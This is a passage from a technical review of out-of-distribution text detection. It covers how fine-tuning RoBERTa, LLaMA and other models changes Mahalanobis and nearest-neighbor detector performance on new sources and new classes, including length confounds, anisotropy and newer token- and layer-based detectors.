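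Fine-tuning splits the training texts into two classes centred on (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each still with a variance of 1. The threshold stays at 5.99, since almost every training text is nearest to its own centre. The foreign text moves to (3, 1). Its squared distance is (3 − 5)² + 1² = 5 from one centre and (3 + 5)² + 1² = 65 from the other. The score is the smaller distance, 5, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts the text.

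The split into classes doesn't cause this failure by itself. The table shows what would happen if the foreign text ended up elsewhere.

| Position after fine-tuning | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | Accepted |
| (3, 6), keeping its original height | 40 | Flagged |
| (0, 1), halfway between the classes | 26 | Flagged |

The detector accepts the foreign text only if it comes within 2.45 units of a class centre, which means losing most of the height that distinguished it. Acceptance becomes easier with more classes because the detector accepts everything inside the circle around each class centre. There are now two circles instead of one, and there would be twenty with twenty well-separated classes.

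Tighter classes make out-of-domain text easier to detect. If fine-tuning also reduced the vertical variance within each class from 1 to 0.16, the text at (3, 1) would score 4 + 1/0.16 = 10.25, and the detector would flag it. A detector fitted to the tuned model can therefore get better or worse, depending on whether the classes tighten faster than out-of-domain text moves towards them.

The two scores can also disagree. A foreign text at (1, 0) has a Mahalanobis score of 16, well above the threshold. But the nearest-neighbor detector would accept it, because it lies in the same direction as the centre at (5, 0) and the two match once scaled to length 1.

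### Where foreign texts end up

Uppaal and colleagues similarly explain the harm to detection by proposing that the tuned model maps an out-of-domain text toward one of its classes, but the text doesn't quite fit, so it ends up between the most similar class clusters. This explanation is inferred from two-dimensional plots, whereas the angles between and within classes were measured in all 768 dimensions.

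Such plots can misrepresent distances. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so no flat picture can correctly show twenty class centres that are all about 92 degrees apart. A foreign text can also appear to lie between two classes when it is far from both in a direction the plot leaves out. In the example above, a text at (0, 0, 8) in three dimensions would appear exactly halfway between the two centres.

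One of the paper's measurements partly tests this account. It compares how far foreign and familiar texts were from the nearest class centre. For the newsgroup model, the foreign text was RTE, a set of sentence pairs drawn from news and Wikipedia. The foreign texts were 26.6 degrees further away than the familiar posts after the first epoch and 29.7 degrees further after the tenth. The familiar posts were typically 24.3 degrees from the nearest centre after the first epoch and 14.3 degrees after the tenth, so the foreign texts were at roughly 51 and then 44 degrees. The foreign texts apparently did move towards the classes, but the familiar posts moved more.

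An average angle of 44 degrees fits the plots, since a text halfway between two centres 92 degrees apart would be 46 degrees from each. But the angle would be about the same if half of a text's squared length lay along one class centre and the other half in a direction that no class uses, and a Mahalanobis detector would easily flag that text. The average also doesn't show where the wrongly accepted texts are. Detection of RTE got slightly worse over the same ten epochs even though the average gap widened, so the errors probably come from a minority of texts much closer to a class than 44 degrees.

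## New domains and new classes: opposite effects on detection

Fine-tuning usually makes a detector worse at identifying text from a new source, but better at identifying a new class of text from the same source. Two research groups reported these opposite effects in 2023, working mainly with RoBERTa. The gain on new classes is well supported, but the loss on new sources is harder to measure because most of the tests compared long texts with short ones, which a detector can tell apart by length alone.

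### What is new about the text

Arora, Huang and He (2021) introduced the distinction between background shift and semantic shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which don't. In a film review labeled for sentiment, "beautifully" is a semantic feature, while "movie" is a background feature because it appears in both good and bad reviews. A book review has "book" in place of "movie" but uses much the same words of praise.

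SST-2 and IMDB, both collections of film reviews, are the standard example of background shift. The same labels apply to both, but IMDB's reviews are longer and more professional.

For semantic shift, researchers usually split one dataset by class. Uppaal and colleagues did this with NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost articles sorted by section. They trained on some sections and held out others, including travel, weddings and sports. The held-out articles come from the same publication, but none of the training labels fits them. Near-synonyms such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" had to go on the same side of the split, or some of the held-out articles would have fitted a training label.

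In many benchmark pairs, both the domain and the classes change. If a model trained on 20 Newsgroups receives sentence pairs from RTE, the source, format and task are all new. Uppaal and colleagues classify this pair as semantic shift. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses that term only for new classes from the same source and calls pairs like this one "cross-task". As a result, untuned models appear excellent at detecting semantic shift in one paper and poor at it in the other, though the findings agree. Arora and colleagues exclude such pairs on the grounds that users normally know what task a model is for.

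### Detection before and after fine-tuning

Both groups report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random OOD text a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts, so 0% is perfect and 95% is guessing.

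Uppaal and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as the training data and RTE as the foreign text, the untuned model had an FPR95 of 0%. The best of three fine-tuning recipes, which used a supervised contrastive loss, had one of 24.8%. Its AUROC was still 0.952, but at the FPR95 threshold it would mistake about 740 of the 3,000 RTE texts for in-domain text.

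Fine-tuning harmed detection more on film reviews. With IMDB as the training data and cross-entropy as the loss, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 0.4% of SST-2 texts before fine-tuning, 25% after one epoch and 62% after ten. Accuracy on IMDB was 94% after both one and ten epochs, so the extra training more than doubled the detector's errors with almost no gain in accuracy.

Fine-tuning improved detection of articles from held-out news sections. The nearest-neighbor AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.925, and FPR95 fell from 84.5% to 46.5%, which means the detector still accepted nearly half of the articles from unseen sections. (The main results list identical figures for cross-entropy and the contrastive loss in this case, so they can't be used to compare the two.) With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC rose from 0.550, close to chance, to 0.877. The entire nearest-neighbor gain came in the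 first epoch. The next nine epochs raised classification accuracy from 75% to 89% but left detection about the same.

Most of these results come from single training runs, but Chen and colleagues tested eight pairs and averaged over five random seeds, again with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 0.933 to 0.723 under background shift and raised it from 0.742 to 0.885 under semantic shift. The table gives FPR95 for each pair and the average text length in tokens.

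| Training data | New text | Length, training / new | FPR95, untuned | FPR95, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 19 / 230 | 0% | 91% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 230 / 19 | 2% | 48% |
| Tweets, labeled for toxicity | Wikipedia comments | 17 / 68 | 44% | 88% |
| Wikipedia comments, labeled for toxicity | Tweets | 68 / 17 | 74% | 96% |
| NewsCategory, 5 sections | Other sections | 30 / 29 | 90% | 58% |
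| AGNews, 4 topics | Other topics | 23 / 21 | 88% | 64% |
| ROSTD, 12 kinds of request | Unknown requests | 7 / 7 | 31% | 1% |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Unknown requests | 8 / 9 | 73% | 12% |

All eight pairs go in the expected direction, which is strong evidence that the reversal is real. But the untuned model is near perfect only on the two film-review pairs. On the toxicity pairs it misses 44% and 74% of the out-of-domain comments, so the phrase "near perfect" in the title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper doesn't describe background shift in general.

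Fine-tuning also improves detection much more for requests to a digital assistant than for news. The number of classes may explain this difference, since the news models learned only four or five. Arora and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they moved news sections in batches from the training set to the OOD set, and detection improved as the number of trained classes fell. But they scored novelty by the classifier's confidence, not by distance, so their result doesn't rule the explanation out.

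It seems more likely that news sections overlap. To get a rough ceiling on detection, Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on both sides of each split, so it had seen examples of the "new" text. It separated five news sections from the others with an AUROC of only 0.72, compared with 0.967 or more on their pairs of different sources.

### What the labels reward

A newsgroup classifier lowers its loss by placing posts about hockey far from posts about cryptography. This requires representing subject matter, so a post on an unfamiliar subject has some chance of landing away from the trained classes. But no label depends on whether a text is a newsgroup post, so keeping that information prominent does not lower the loss.

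For an ideal classifier, Arora and colleagues make this exact. Let *s* be a text's semantic features, *b* its background features and *y* its label. If *b* is independent of *s* and *y* together, then

p(*y* | *s*, *b*) = p(*s* | *y*) p(*b*) p(*y*) / ( p(*s*) p(*b*) ) = p(*s* | *y*) p(*y*) / p(*s*)

The background cancels out, so a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence can't detect a background shift of any size. Distance scores use the hidden vectors, where *b* may well remain, so by this argument they should tend to miss background shifts but not fail completely.

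If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should harm detection less when the training objective depends on the background. Arora and colleagues' main experiment fits that prediction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify texts and used its confidence as one detection score. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the next token of the same texts and used its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts them. Next-token prediction depends on every word, including the background ones. Perplexity gave better detection on 11 of 12 background shifts, while confidence did better on both semantic shifts. The two detectors differ in architecture as well as objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

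*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reproduces older BERT results that include a closer comparison. In one method, BERT learns to distinguish in-distribution texts from an auxiliary dataset, so the labels identify the source. With a Mahalanobis score, this training raised the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.970 for distinguishing SST from other corpora. The harm to detection of new sources evidently comes from training on labels that ignore the source, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

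The same reasoning explains why tuned detectors still miss so many new classes. The model is trained to tell politics from business, and an article about college may look enough like one of the trained sections to go undetected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier trained only to separate its own classes is the wrong tool for finding inputs from outside them, and that the mismatch is most apparent with unseen classes. That is a fair objection to treating an AUROC of 0.925 as a solution. But it concerns what such a detector can guarantee, and is compatible with the finding that a tuned model usually detects new classes better than an untuned one.

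### Whether a missed background shift matters

A classifier that places an IMDB review among the positive SST-2 reviews may be working correctly. Arora and colleagues' SST-2 model was 93.8% accurate on SST-2, 92.0% on IMDB and 94.4% on Yelp, a set of business reviews. The model's confidence was almost useless for detecting the Yelp reviews (AUROC 0.575), but rejecting them would mostly have discarded correct answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to work on adapting models to new domains than on detecting the shift.

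Other background shifts do cause errors. The accuracy of a model trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on one kind of text, fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 77.9% on MNLI and 67.5% on RTE. Chen and colleagues argue for rejecting out-of-domain text when mistakes have serious consequences, even if the model would have answered correctly on some of it.

With a new class, every answer the classifier could give is wrong, so each text the detector misses is an error. With a new source, a missed text is an error only if the classifier also mislabels it, and neither FPR95 nor AUROC measures that. A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers should check the classifier's accuracy on text from the new source before worrying that the detector accepts it.

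### How much of it is length

IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 texts average 19, and Chen and colleagues point out that length is enough to separate them. In their benchmark, the two datasets in every background pair differ in length by a factor of at least four, while those in every semantic pair differ by at most two tokens. Comparing background pairs (new sources) with semantic pairs (new classes) therefore also compares datasets of very different lengths with datasets of similar length.

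The untuned model's errors follow the same pattern. It missed 0% to 2% of out-of-domain texts when the lengths differed twelvefold and 44% to 74% when they differed fourfold. Within the toxicity pairs, it did worse when the longer texts were the training data. The Wikipedia comments probably include many short ones, so a tweet's length would look normal among them.

Chen and colleagues' cross-task results support the same conclusion. They tested the same five sets of short texts, averaging 10 to 48 tokens, against each of two training sets, and also tested the two training sets against each other. The untuned model missed 0.01% of the foreign texts when the training data was 20 Newsgroups, which averages 289 tokens, and 36% when it was SST-2. Newsgroup posts are unusual in ways besides length, but the near-perfect score clearly depends on the training data as well as on the model.

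Length can't fully explain these results, however. Of the seven out-of-domain datasets that Uppaal and colleagues tested against newsgroup posts, only IMDB has texts of similar length. The untuned model separated the other six almost perfectly and IMDB less well, which fits the length explanation, but the Mahalanobis detector still missed only 1.2% of the IMDB reviews. On ROSTD, where familiar and unknown requests both average seven tokens, the untuned model reached an AUROC of 0.952.

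*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) provides direct evidence that untuned representations contain information about text length. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, then averaged the token vectors that an untuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, produced for each excerpt. The average cosine similarity between two comments was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, although the comments, authors and topics were the same at both lengths.

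Subtracting the overall mean didn't remove the effect. The average cosine was then 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each occupied a region of their own. A detector fitted to long reviews could therefore flag a text just because it is short. However, the same cosine hardly varied with length in a version of MPNet trained to compare sentences. Liu and Shu didn't test novelty detection or RoBERTa, so their result makes the length explanation plausible for the film reviews but doesn't prove it.

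### Tests that hold length constant

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, compared detectors before and after matching the lengths of normal and anomalous texts. To match them, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by length and kept equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. The detectors used Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model, without fine-tuning it for the task. Their scores summarize how a text's vectors change from layer to layer, unlike the scores that Uppaal and Chen used.

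| Score | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and drift of token vectors | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Mahalanobis-type distance on nine summary features | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Nearly all of one score's apparent success came from differences in length, while matching texts by length did not lower the other score's AUROC. It's therefore impossible to predict how much a given detector depends on length. Matching also changes which texts remain in the test. For the distance score on spam, Saghir could keep only 30% of the inputs, so some of the change may reflect the kind of message that remained.

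In another length-controlled test of their two fine-tuned detectors, Arora and colleagues added a passage of unrelated text to each SST-2 review, taken from Wikipedia for the in-distribution examples and from online comments for the OOD examples. Both sets received passages of the same length, from 25 to 200 words. Perplexity detected the change of source better as the passages grew, while the classifier's confidence responded much less. Ignoring length therefore doesn't fully explain the classifier's weakness on new sources.

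Their results on full-length reviews suggest that SST-2 makes the task much easier. When one of the two datasets was SST-2, perplexity separated review collections with an AUROC of 0.969 to 0.989. Between IMDB and Yelp, which both contain longer reviews, its AUROC was 0.779 in one direction and 0.866 in the other. IMDB and Yelp would be a good test for the untuned distance detectors too, but neither Uppaal nor Chen included Yelp.

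A simpler check would be to cut IMDB reviews to 19 tokens and run the detector fitted on full IMDB reviews on them. If it flags them as readily as it flags SST-2, it is mostly responding to length. Such a detector may still be useful if the out-of-domain texts a system receives really are shorter, but it would also reject short IMDB reviews and might accept long texts from any other source.

Smaller changes of background are even harder to detect. Arora and colleagues tested MNLI sentence pairs with spelling errors, or with "and true is true" added to the second sentence. A word-count classifier trained on examples of these changes could detect them almost perfectly. Perplexity scored 0.439 and 0.424, worse than guessing, and the fine-tuned classifier's confidence scored 0.577 and 0.617. They didn't test distances in an untuned model, but a short phrase or a misspelled word leaves most of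 the text unchanged, so there is little reason to expect near-perfect detection with that method either.

### Other models and newer results

The reversal also appears in other encoder models, but the untuned model's advantage on new sources varies a lot. Chen and colleagues repeated their eight tests with BERT and with RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters as the standard version.

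| Model | New sources, untuned | New sources, tuned | New classes, untuned | New classes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61% | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 81% | 71% | 34% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59% | 83% | 84% | 35% |

These are average FPR95 values with the Mahalanobis score. The models have nearly the same values after fine-tuning but differ before it. Standard RoBERTa, which produced the most striking results, is unusually good at recognising new sources.

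Part of the untuned model's weakness on new classes comes from using the first token's vector. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, RoBERTa's FPR95 fell from 71% to 48% on new classes but rose from 30% to 36% on new sources. Averaging made almost no difference in Uppaal and colleagues' tests, where both methods were already near perfect. With averaged vectors, fine-tuning still lowers FPR95 on new classes, but by 14 percentage points instead of 37.

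Newer base models narrow the gap further. Barkley and colleagues used averaged vectors from untuned Qwen3 models and a Mahalanobis score with a single centre, which needs no class labels. AUROC for detecting unknown requests in CLINC150 was 0.791 with BERT, 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter version. A tuned RoBERTa reached 0.976 in Chen's version of this test. The larger models did not improve detection when the task was to distinguish SST from other corpora, where AUROC was 0.965 with BERT and 0.951 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

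Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen models now rival fine-tuned ones, but the fine-tuned models in their text comparisons are BERT models adapted without the task's labels. They didn't train Qwen3 on the CLINC150 labels, so their results don't show how much that would improve detection.

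## Whether large generative models behave the same way

Fine-tuning helps large generative models detect new classes, as it does small encoders, but so far there is little sign that it makes them worse at detecting new sources. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, using Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They trained the models to write out the class name, which may explain part of the difference from RoBERTa. But they didn't test the kind of shift that did the most damage in RoBERTa.

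### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

In the "far" tests, the in-domain texts were either SST-2 film reviews or 20 Newsgroups posts, and the out-of-domain texts came from other datasets, such as factual questions and image captions. For the "near" tests, Liu and colleagues trained on half of the intents in CLINC150's banking or travel requests and used the other half as new classes. They used LoRA to fine-tune only the attention matrices. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, with FPR95 in parentheses.

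| Familiar texts | 7B, untuned | 7B, tuned | 65B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far) | 0.991 (0%) | 0.993 (0.4%) | 0.991 (0.7%) |
| 20 Newsgroups (far) | 0.997 (0%) | 0.995 (0.3%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| Banking requests (near) | 0.896 (57%) | 0.958 (23%) | 0.951 (26%) |
| Travel requests (near) | 0.895 (68%) | 0.980 (5%) | 0.959 (18%) |

On the near tests, tuning the 7B model helped at least as much as switching to an untuned model nine times its size. On banking requests, nearly all of the gain from size came with the largest model, since the untuned 13B and 30B models scored 0.905 and 0.895. Liu and colleagues give no tuned results for the larger LLaMA models, so we don't know how much tuning would add to a model that already does well.

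Among the untuned Qwen3 models that Barkley and colleagues tested, larger ones also detected unknown requests better. A second detector in the same experiments used a small diffusion model, trained on the frozen vectors, to estimate how typical a new vector was of its surroundings. Its AUROC for distinguishing SST from other corpora rose from 0.764 with the smallest Qwen3 to 0.949 with the largest, almost matching the Mahalanobis detector, so the choice of detector mattered much less with the largest model.

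The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still repeats the conclusion that large language models detect OOD text well without fine-tuning. This is true of the far tests, but on the near tests the untuned 7B model's detector accepted more than half of the new requests as in-domain.

The far tests show a contrast with RoBERTa on newsgroup posts. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's best detector accepted about a quarter of the foreign sentence pairs from RTE, while LLaMA's accepted 0.3% of foreign texts across several datasets, including RTE. But the source, the task and often the text length all change together in these tests. Fine-tuning harmed RoBERTa most on film reviews from a new source, where the labels still apply. Liu and colleagues excluded IMDB when they trained on SST-2, so their results can't show whether LLaMA avoids that damage. Tuning LLaMA on IMDB and testing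 it on Yelp reviews of similar length would be a better test.

### Generative and classification-head tuning

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA the way researchers usually tune RoBERTa, by replacing the output layer with a new classification head. On SST-2, every detector did worse with this method than with generative tuning, and the distance-based detectors lost the most. This is the best evidence that the training objective causes some of the harm in small encoders, because both versions start from the same pretrained model. Both versions apparently used LoRA, in which case LoRA alone doesn't prevent the harm.

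Their explanation is that generative tuning stays close to the pretraining objective. In-domain texts still form clusters by class, but out-of-domain texts remain clearly separate from them. They support this with two-dimensional plots, which can misrepresent distances, and they compare the objectives on only one dataset.

The new classification head could also cause the harm, separately from the objective, because it starts with random weights, which can lead to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could copy LLaMA's pretrained output weights for "positive" and "negative" into the head before training. If the harm disappeared, the random start would be the cause.

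*CLSGen* (2026) reports that when a generative model was trained only to classify, its written answers agreed less and less with its classifications from the start of training. This fits the idea that training with a separate head weakens the model's pretrained abilities, though the paper doesn't measure novelty detection.

Comparisons between LLaMA and RoBERTa are harder to interpret. On new banking requests, a tuned RoBERTa-large had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.958 for LLaMA-7B. But LLaMA-7B is about twenty times larger, reads text in one direction only, and was pretrained on different and far more text. The early RoBERTa studies also mostly used full fine-tuning, which moved features more than LoRA did in Tomihari and Sato's tests.

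Pretraining alone seems to make a noticeable difference. OPT-6.7B, another generative model from Meta with nearly the same size and general design as LLaMA-7B, reached 0.921 on the banking test after tuning, while LLaMA2-7B reached 0.967. A convincing comparison would train the same model with each of the two objectives, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and test every combination on new sources and new classes.

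### How closely the vectors point the same way

Liu and colleagues attribute much of LLaMA's advantage to its vectors being more spread out. A set of representations is anisotropic if the vectors favor some directions over others, and isotropic if they point equally in all directions. A common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between different texts:

anisotropy = average of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ), over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*

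In the last layer, this average cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.55 for LLaMA-7B on three sets of requests, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 60 degrees. For RoBERTa-large it was about 0.999, or 2 to 3 degrees.

Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a part *m* that all texts share and an individual part *e*ᵢ at right angles to it. If the individual parts have equal lengths and are unrelated to one another, an average cosine of 0.5 means that the two parts are equally long. At 0.999, the individual part is only about 3% as long as the shared part. When the individual parts are this short,

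cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) ≈ 1 − ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖² / (2‖*m*‖²)

Every cosine is then close to 1, and differences between texts appear only in the third decimal place. Raw cosines are therefore a misleading measure of how similar two texts are. But a detector only has to rank texts, and small differences can be enough to rank them correctly. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text, an untuned RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 0.998 using cosine alone.

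On SST-2, the same model scored 0.919 with cosine and 0.971 with the Mahalanobis score. Anisotropy may therefore explain why cosine sometimes does worse than Mahalanobis in RoBERTa. It explains less well why RoBERTa does worse than LLaMA, because RoBERTa also did worse on banking requests with the Mahalanobis score, which removes most of the effect of a shared component.

The shared component may also be confined to a few of the vector's dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated cosine similarity. Rescaling the dimensions can reveal differences that are hidden in the raw measure.

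Liu and colleagues call LLaMA's vectors isotropic, but the vectors are still anisotropic, though less so than RoBERTa's. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-7B, cosines between random directions average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. LLaMA's average cosine of 0.47 is about 30 standard deviations above zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison and finds that typical transformer cosines would be very unlikely in an isotropic space.

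Other generative models have higher average cosines than LLaMA. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites earlier work that found high cosines in GPT-2, which also processes text in one direction. A large size or a one-directional architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's vectors are spread out.

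The result also depends on which vector represents the text. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a language model that updates an internal state as it reads instead of using attention. For ten unrelated sentences, the average cosine similarity was 0.9999 between the final states and 0.453 between the averaged token outputs. Liu and colleagues used the last token for LLaMA, while researchers usually use the first token for RoBERTa, so this choice could explain some of the gap between the two models.

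Low anisotropy isn't always desirable. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that a fully isotropic space can be incompatible with clustered representations. A detector that relies on tight class clusters needs representations that vary more along some directions than others.

### Detectors that use separate tokens and layers

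The detectors described so far reduce each text to one vector, and two very different texts can have the same average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. The tokens of a familiar text lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of a foreign text lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so no detector can tell the texts apart from their averages alone.

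Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction *w*, token *s* with vector *z*ₛ gets the weight

*a*ₛ = exp(*β w* · *z*ₛ) / Σₜ exp(*β w* · *z*ₜ)

For each of many learned directions *w*, the detector computes the weighted average of *w* · *z*ₛ for a text and subtracts the same quantity for all the familiar tokens pooled together. It then sums the squared differences. In the two-token example, with *w* = (1, 1) and *β* = 1, the familiar text has token values of 2 and −2 and a weighted average of 1.93. The foreign text has values of 0 and 0, so its average is 0, and the detector can now separate the two. Setting *β* to 0 restores the plain average.

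Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS-large, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. A Mahalanobis detector using averaged vectors accepted 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles as in-domain, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. Across four out-of-domain datasets, the Mahalanobis detector accepted an average of 40% of texts and AP-OOD accepted 5%. In a separate run, changing only *β* from 0 to 0.25 lowered the average from 59% to 4%, so the weighting accounts for most of the gain.

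The CNN result is relevant to the gap in the LLaMA experiments because the task stays the same and only the publisher changes. PEGASUS was trained to generate text, but the standard detector missed most of the shift, so generative training doesn't guarantee that averaged vectors will reveal a new source. Hofmann and colleagues didn't test PEGASUS before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the failure.

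On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD still mistook an average of 70% of out-of-domain texts for in-domain ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. Hofmann and colleagues also used a sample of out-of-domain text to choose settings such as *β*, even for the version that trains only on in-domain text.

Another approach tracks how a text's active features change from one layer to the next. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used untuned Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They averaged the features over a text's tokens and kept the ten strongest at each layer. From familiar texts, they estimated *p*(*j* | *i*), the probability that feature *j* is active in one layer given that feature *i* was active in the layer before. A text's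 novelty score is the average of −log *p*(*j* | *i*) over its active pairs, so unusual transitions raise the score.

In a preliminary test, checking whether a text's features had appeared in familiar texts gave an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of features in neighboring layers raised it to 0.916, and following features over three layers did not improve it further. Transitions between layers therefore carry information about the domain that a list of active features does not contain.

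The full method's results varied widely across datasets and model sizes. When one of four AGNews topics was familiar and the others were new, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 0.92, compared with 0.77 for a likelihood ratio between the base model and a tuned copy. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.85. On CLINC150, the larger model did better, scoring 0.836 to the smaller model's 0.739. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the dictionary's features are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow intents.

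When newsgroup posts were the familiar text, the smaller Gemma's detector accepted 3% of RTE texts as familiar but 62% of IMDB reviews, the only unfamiliar texts similar in length to the posts. Differences in length may therefore be helping this detector too, although the averaging over tokens was not designed to measure length.

### Sparser activations on harder inputs

Unfamiliar inputs may also change how activity is spread across the coordinates of a single vector. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity as the share of a vector's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates. If a vector has ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and the rest equal to 1, the largest 10% holds 9/18 of the squared length, or 50%. If the 3 grows to 4, the share rises to 16/25, or 64%.

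In Qwen2.5-7B, the last token's final-layer vector became sparser as math problems got harder. Other Qwen and Llama models showed the same trend. In Qwen2.5-3B, the vector also became sparser when wrong options were added to multiple-choice questions, and when the model was given text that contradicted what it had learned.

Despite the paper's title, most of these experiments vary difficulty rather than domain. For a model tuned on math, even a hard math problem is in-domain, and even an easy question about cooking is out-of-domain. Longer inputs also produced sparser vectors, so a detector based on sparsity could misclassify a long, familiar text as unfamiliar.

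The closest test of distribution shift used small transformers that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on invented facts. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the vector's squared length for memorized facts and 30.1% for facts that required unfamiliar combinations of rules. This half-point difference is far too small to classify individual texts, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for single inputs. The smaller models showed no clear trend.

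In their training curves, the share in the top 5% on a fixed set of training examples rose from about 27.5% to almost 32% as the model learned the task, then fell back to about 28% while accuracy stayed high. If fine-tuning follows the same course, in-domain vectors would first become sparser and later denser, and a detector fitted early could become miscalibrated. They didn't test this on an already pretrained model.

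### What "out-of-distribution" means for a general model

For a classifier, the fine-tuning data defines what is familiar. Under the usual definition, which Hofmann and colleagues state formally, a text *x* is out-of-distribution if *p*(*x*) < *ε*, where *p* is the distribution of the familiar data and *ε* is a small threshold. Applying this definition requires specifying *p*.

LLaMA's pretraining data probably included film reviews and newsgroup posts, possibly including some of the test texts. When a detector that uses LLaMA flags a film review as out-of-domain, the review differs from the reference sample of newsgroup posts but isn't necessarily new to the model. The flag is still useful to a developer who built the system for newsgroup posts, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge to handle the review.

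A general assistant has no such narrow reference sample. Its developers pretrain it on a huge corpus and then train it further in several stages, each with different data. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this makes *p* ambiguous, and that few texts fall clearly outside such a broad corpus.

Detection was harder in their test on Pythia-160M, a small generative model, where they treated its whole pretraining corpus, the Pile, as in-distribution and five other collections as out-of-distribution. AP-OOD averaged an AUROC of 0.867, and the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.678. Both detected tweets well, with scores of at least 0.98. On companies' annual reports, AP-OOD scored only 0.681 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.547, perhaps because the Pile contains similar prose.

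Outsiders usually can't fit such a detector to a large commercial model because they don't have its training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, add that computing statistics over a full corpus would take too much computation, and that a small sample could be biased. They instead adapt OOD scores to predict whether an answer is wrong, which users of a general assistant are more likely to care about. One score measures how far the model's final vector is from the point where the model would choose a different token. On commonsense questions, it distinguished wrong answers from right ones with a modest AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for perplexity.

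An operator can also define the familiar distribution by giving examples of the requests a system should handle, as Shaheen and Mendelson propose. The boundary then depends on the operator's categories, which can overlap. When Shaheen and Mendelson treated business news as familiar and technology news as foreign, the technology articles that the detector scored as most familiar were mostly about earnings and markets. One reported higher profits at Intel. Accepting that article counts as an error under the dataset's labels, but it might be useful to an operator who wanted business news.

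## Whether information is lost or rearranged

When a detector stops recognising text from a new source after fine-tuning, the model's vectors may have lost the information that set that text apart, or may still contain it in a form the detector can't use. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from frozen vectors, can partly separate these cases. Probe results suggest that much of the information survives fine-tuning, often along a different direction. The clearest losses are in the upper layers and involve properties the task doesn't need.

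### Gone, faint or rotated

Suppose a base model's vectors encode text length, and fine-tuning on sentiment changes this information. Fine-tuning could remove the information, so that length no longer affects the vectors. It could weaken the information, so that length still shifts the vectors but by much less. Or it could rotate the information, so that length shifts the vectors as much as before but in another direction.

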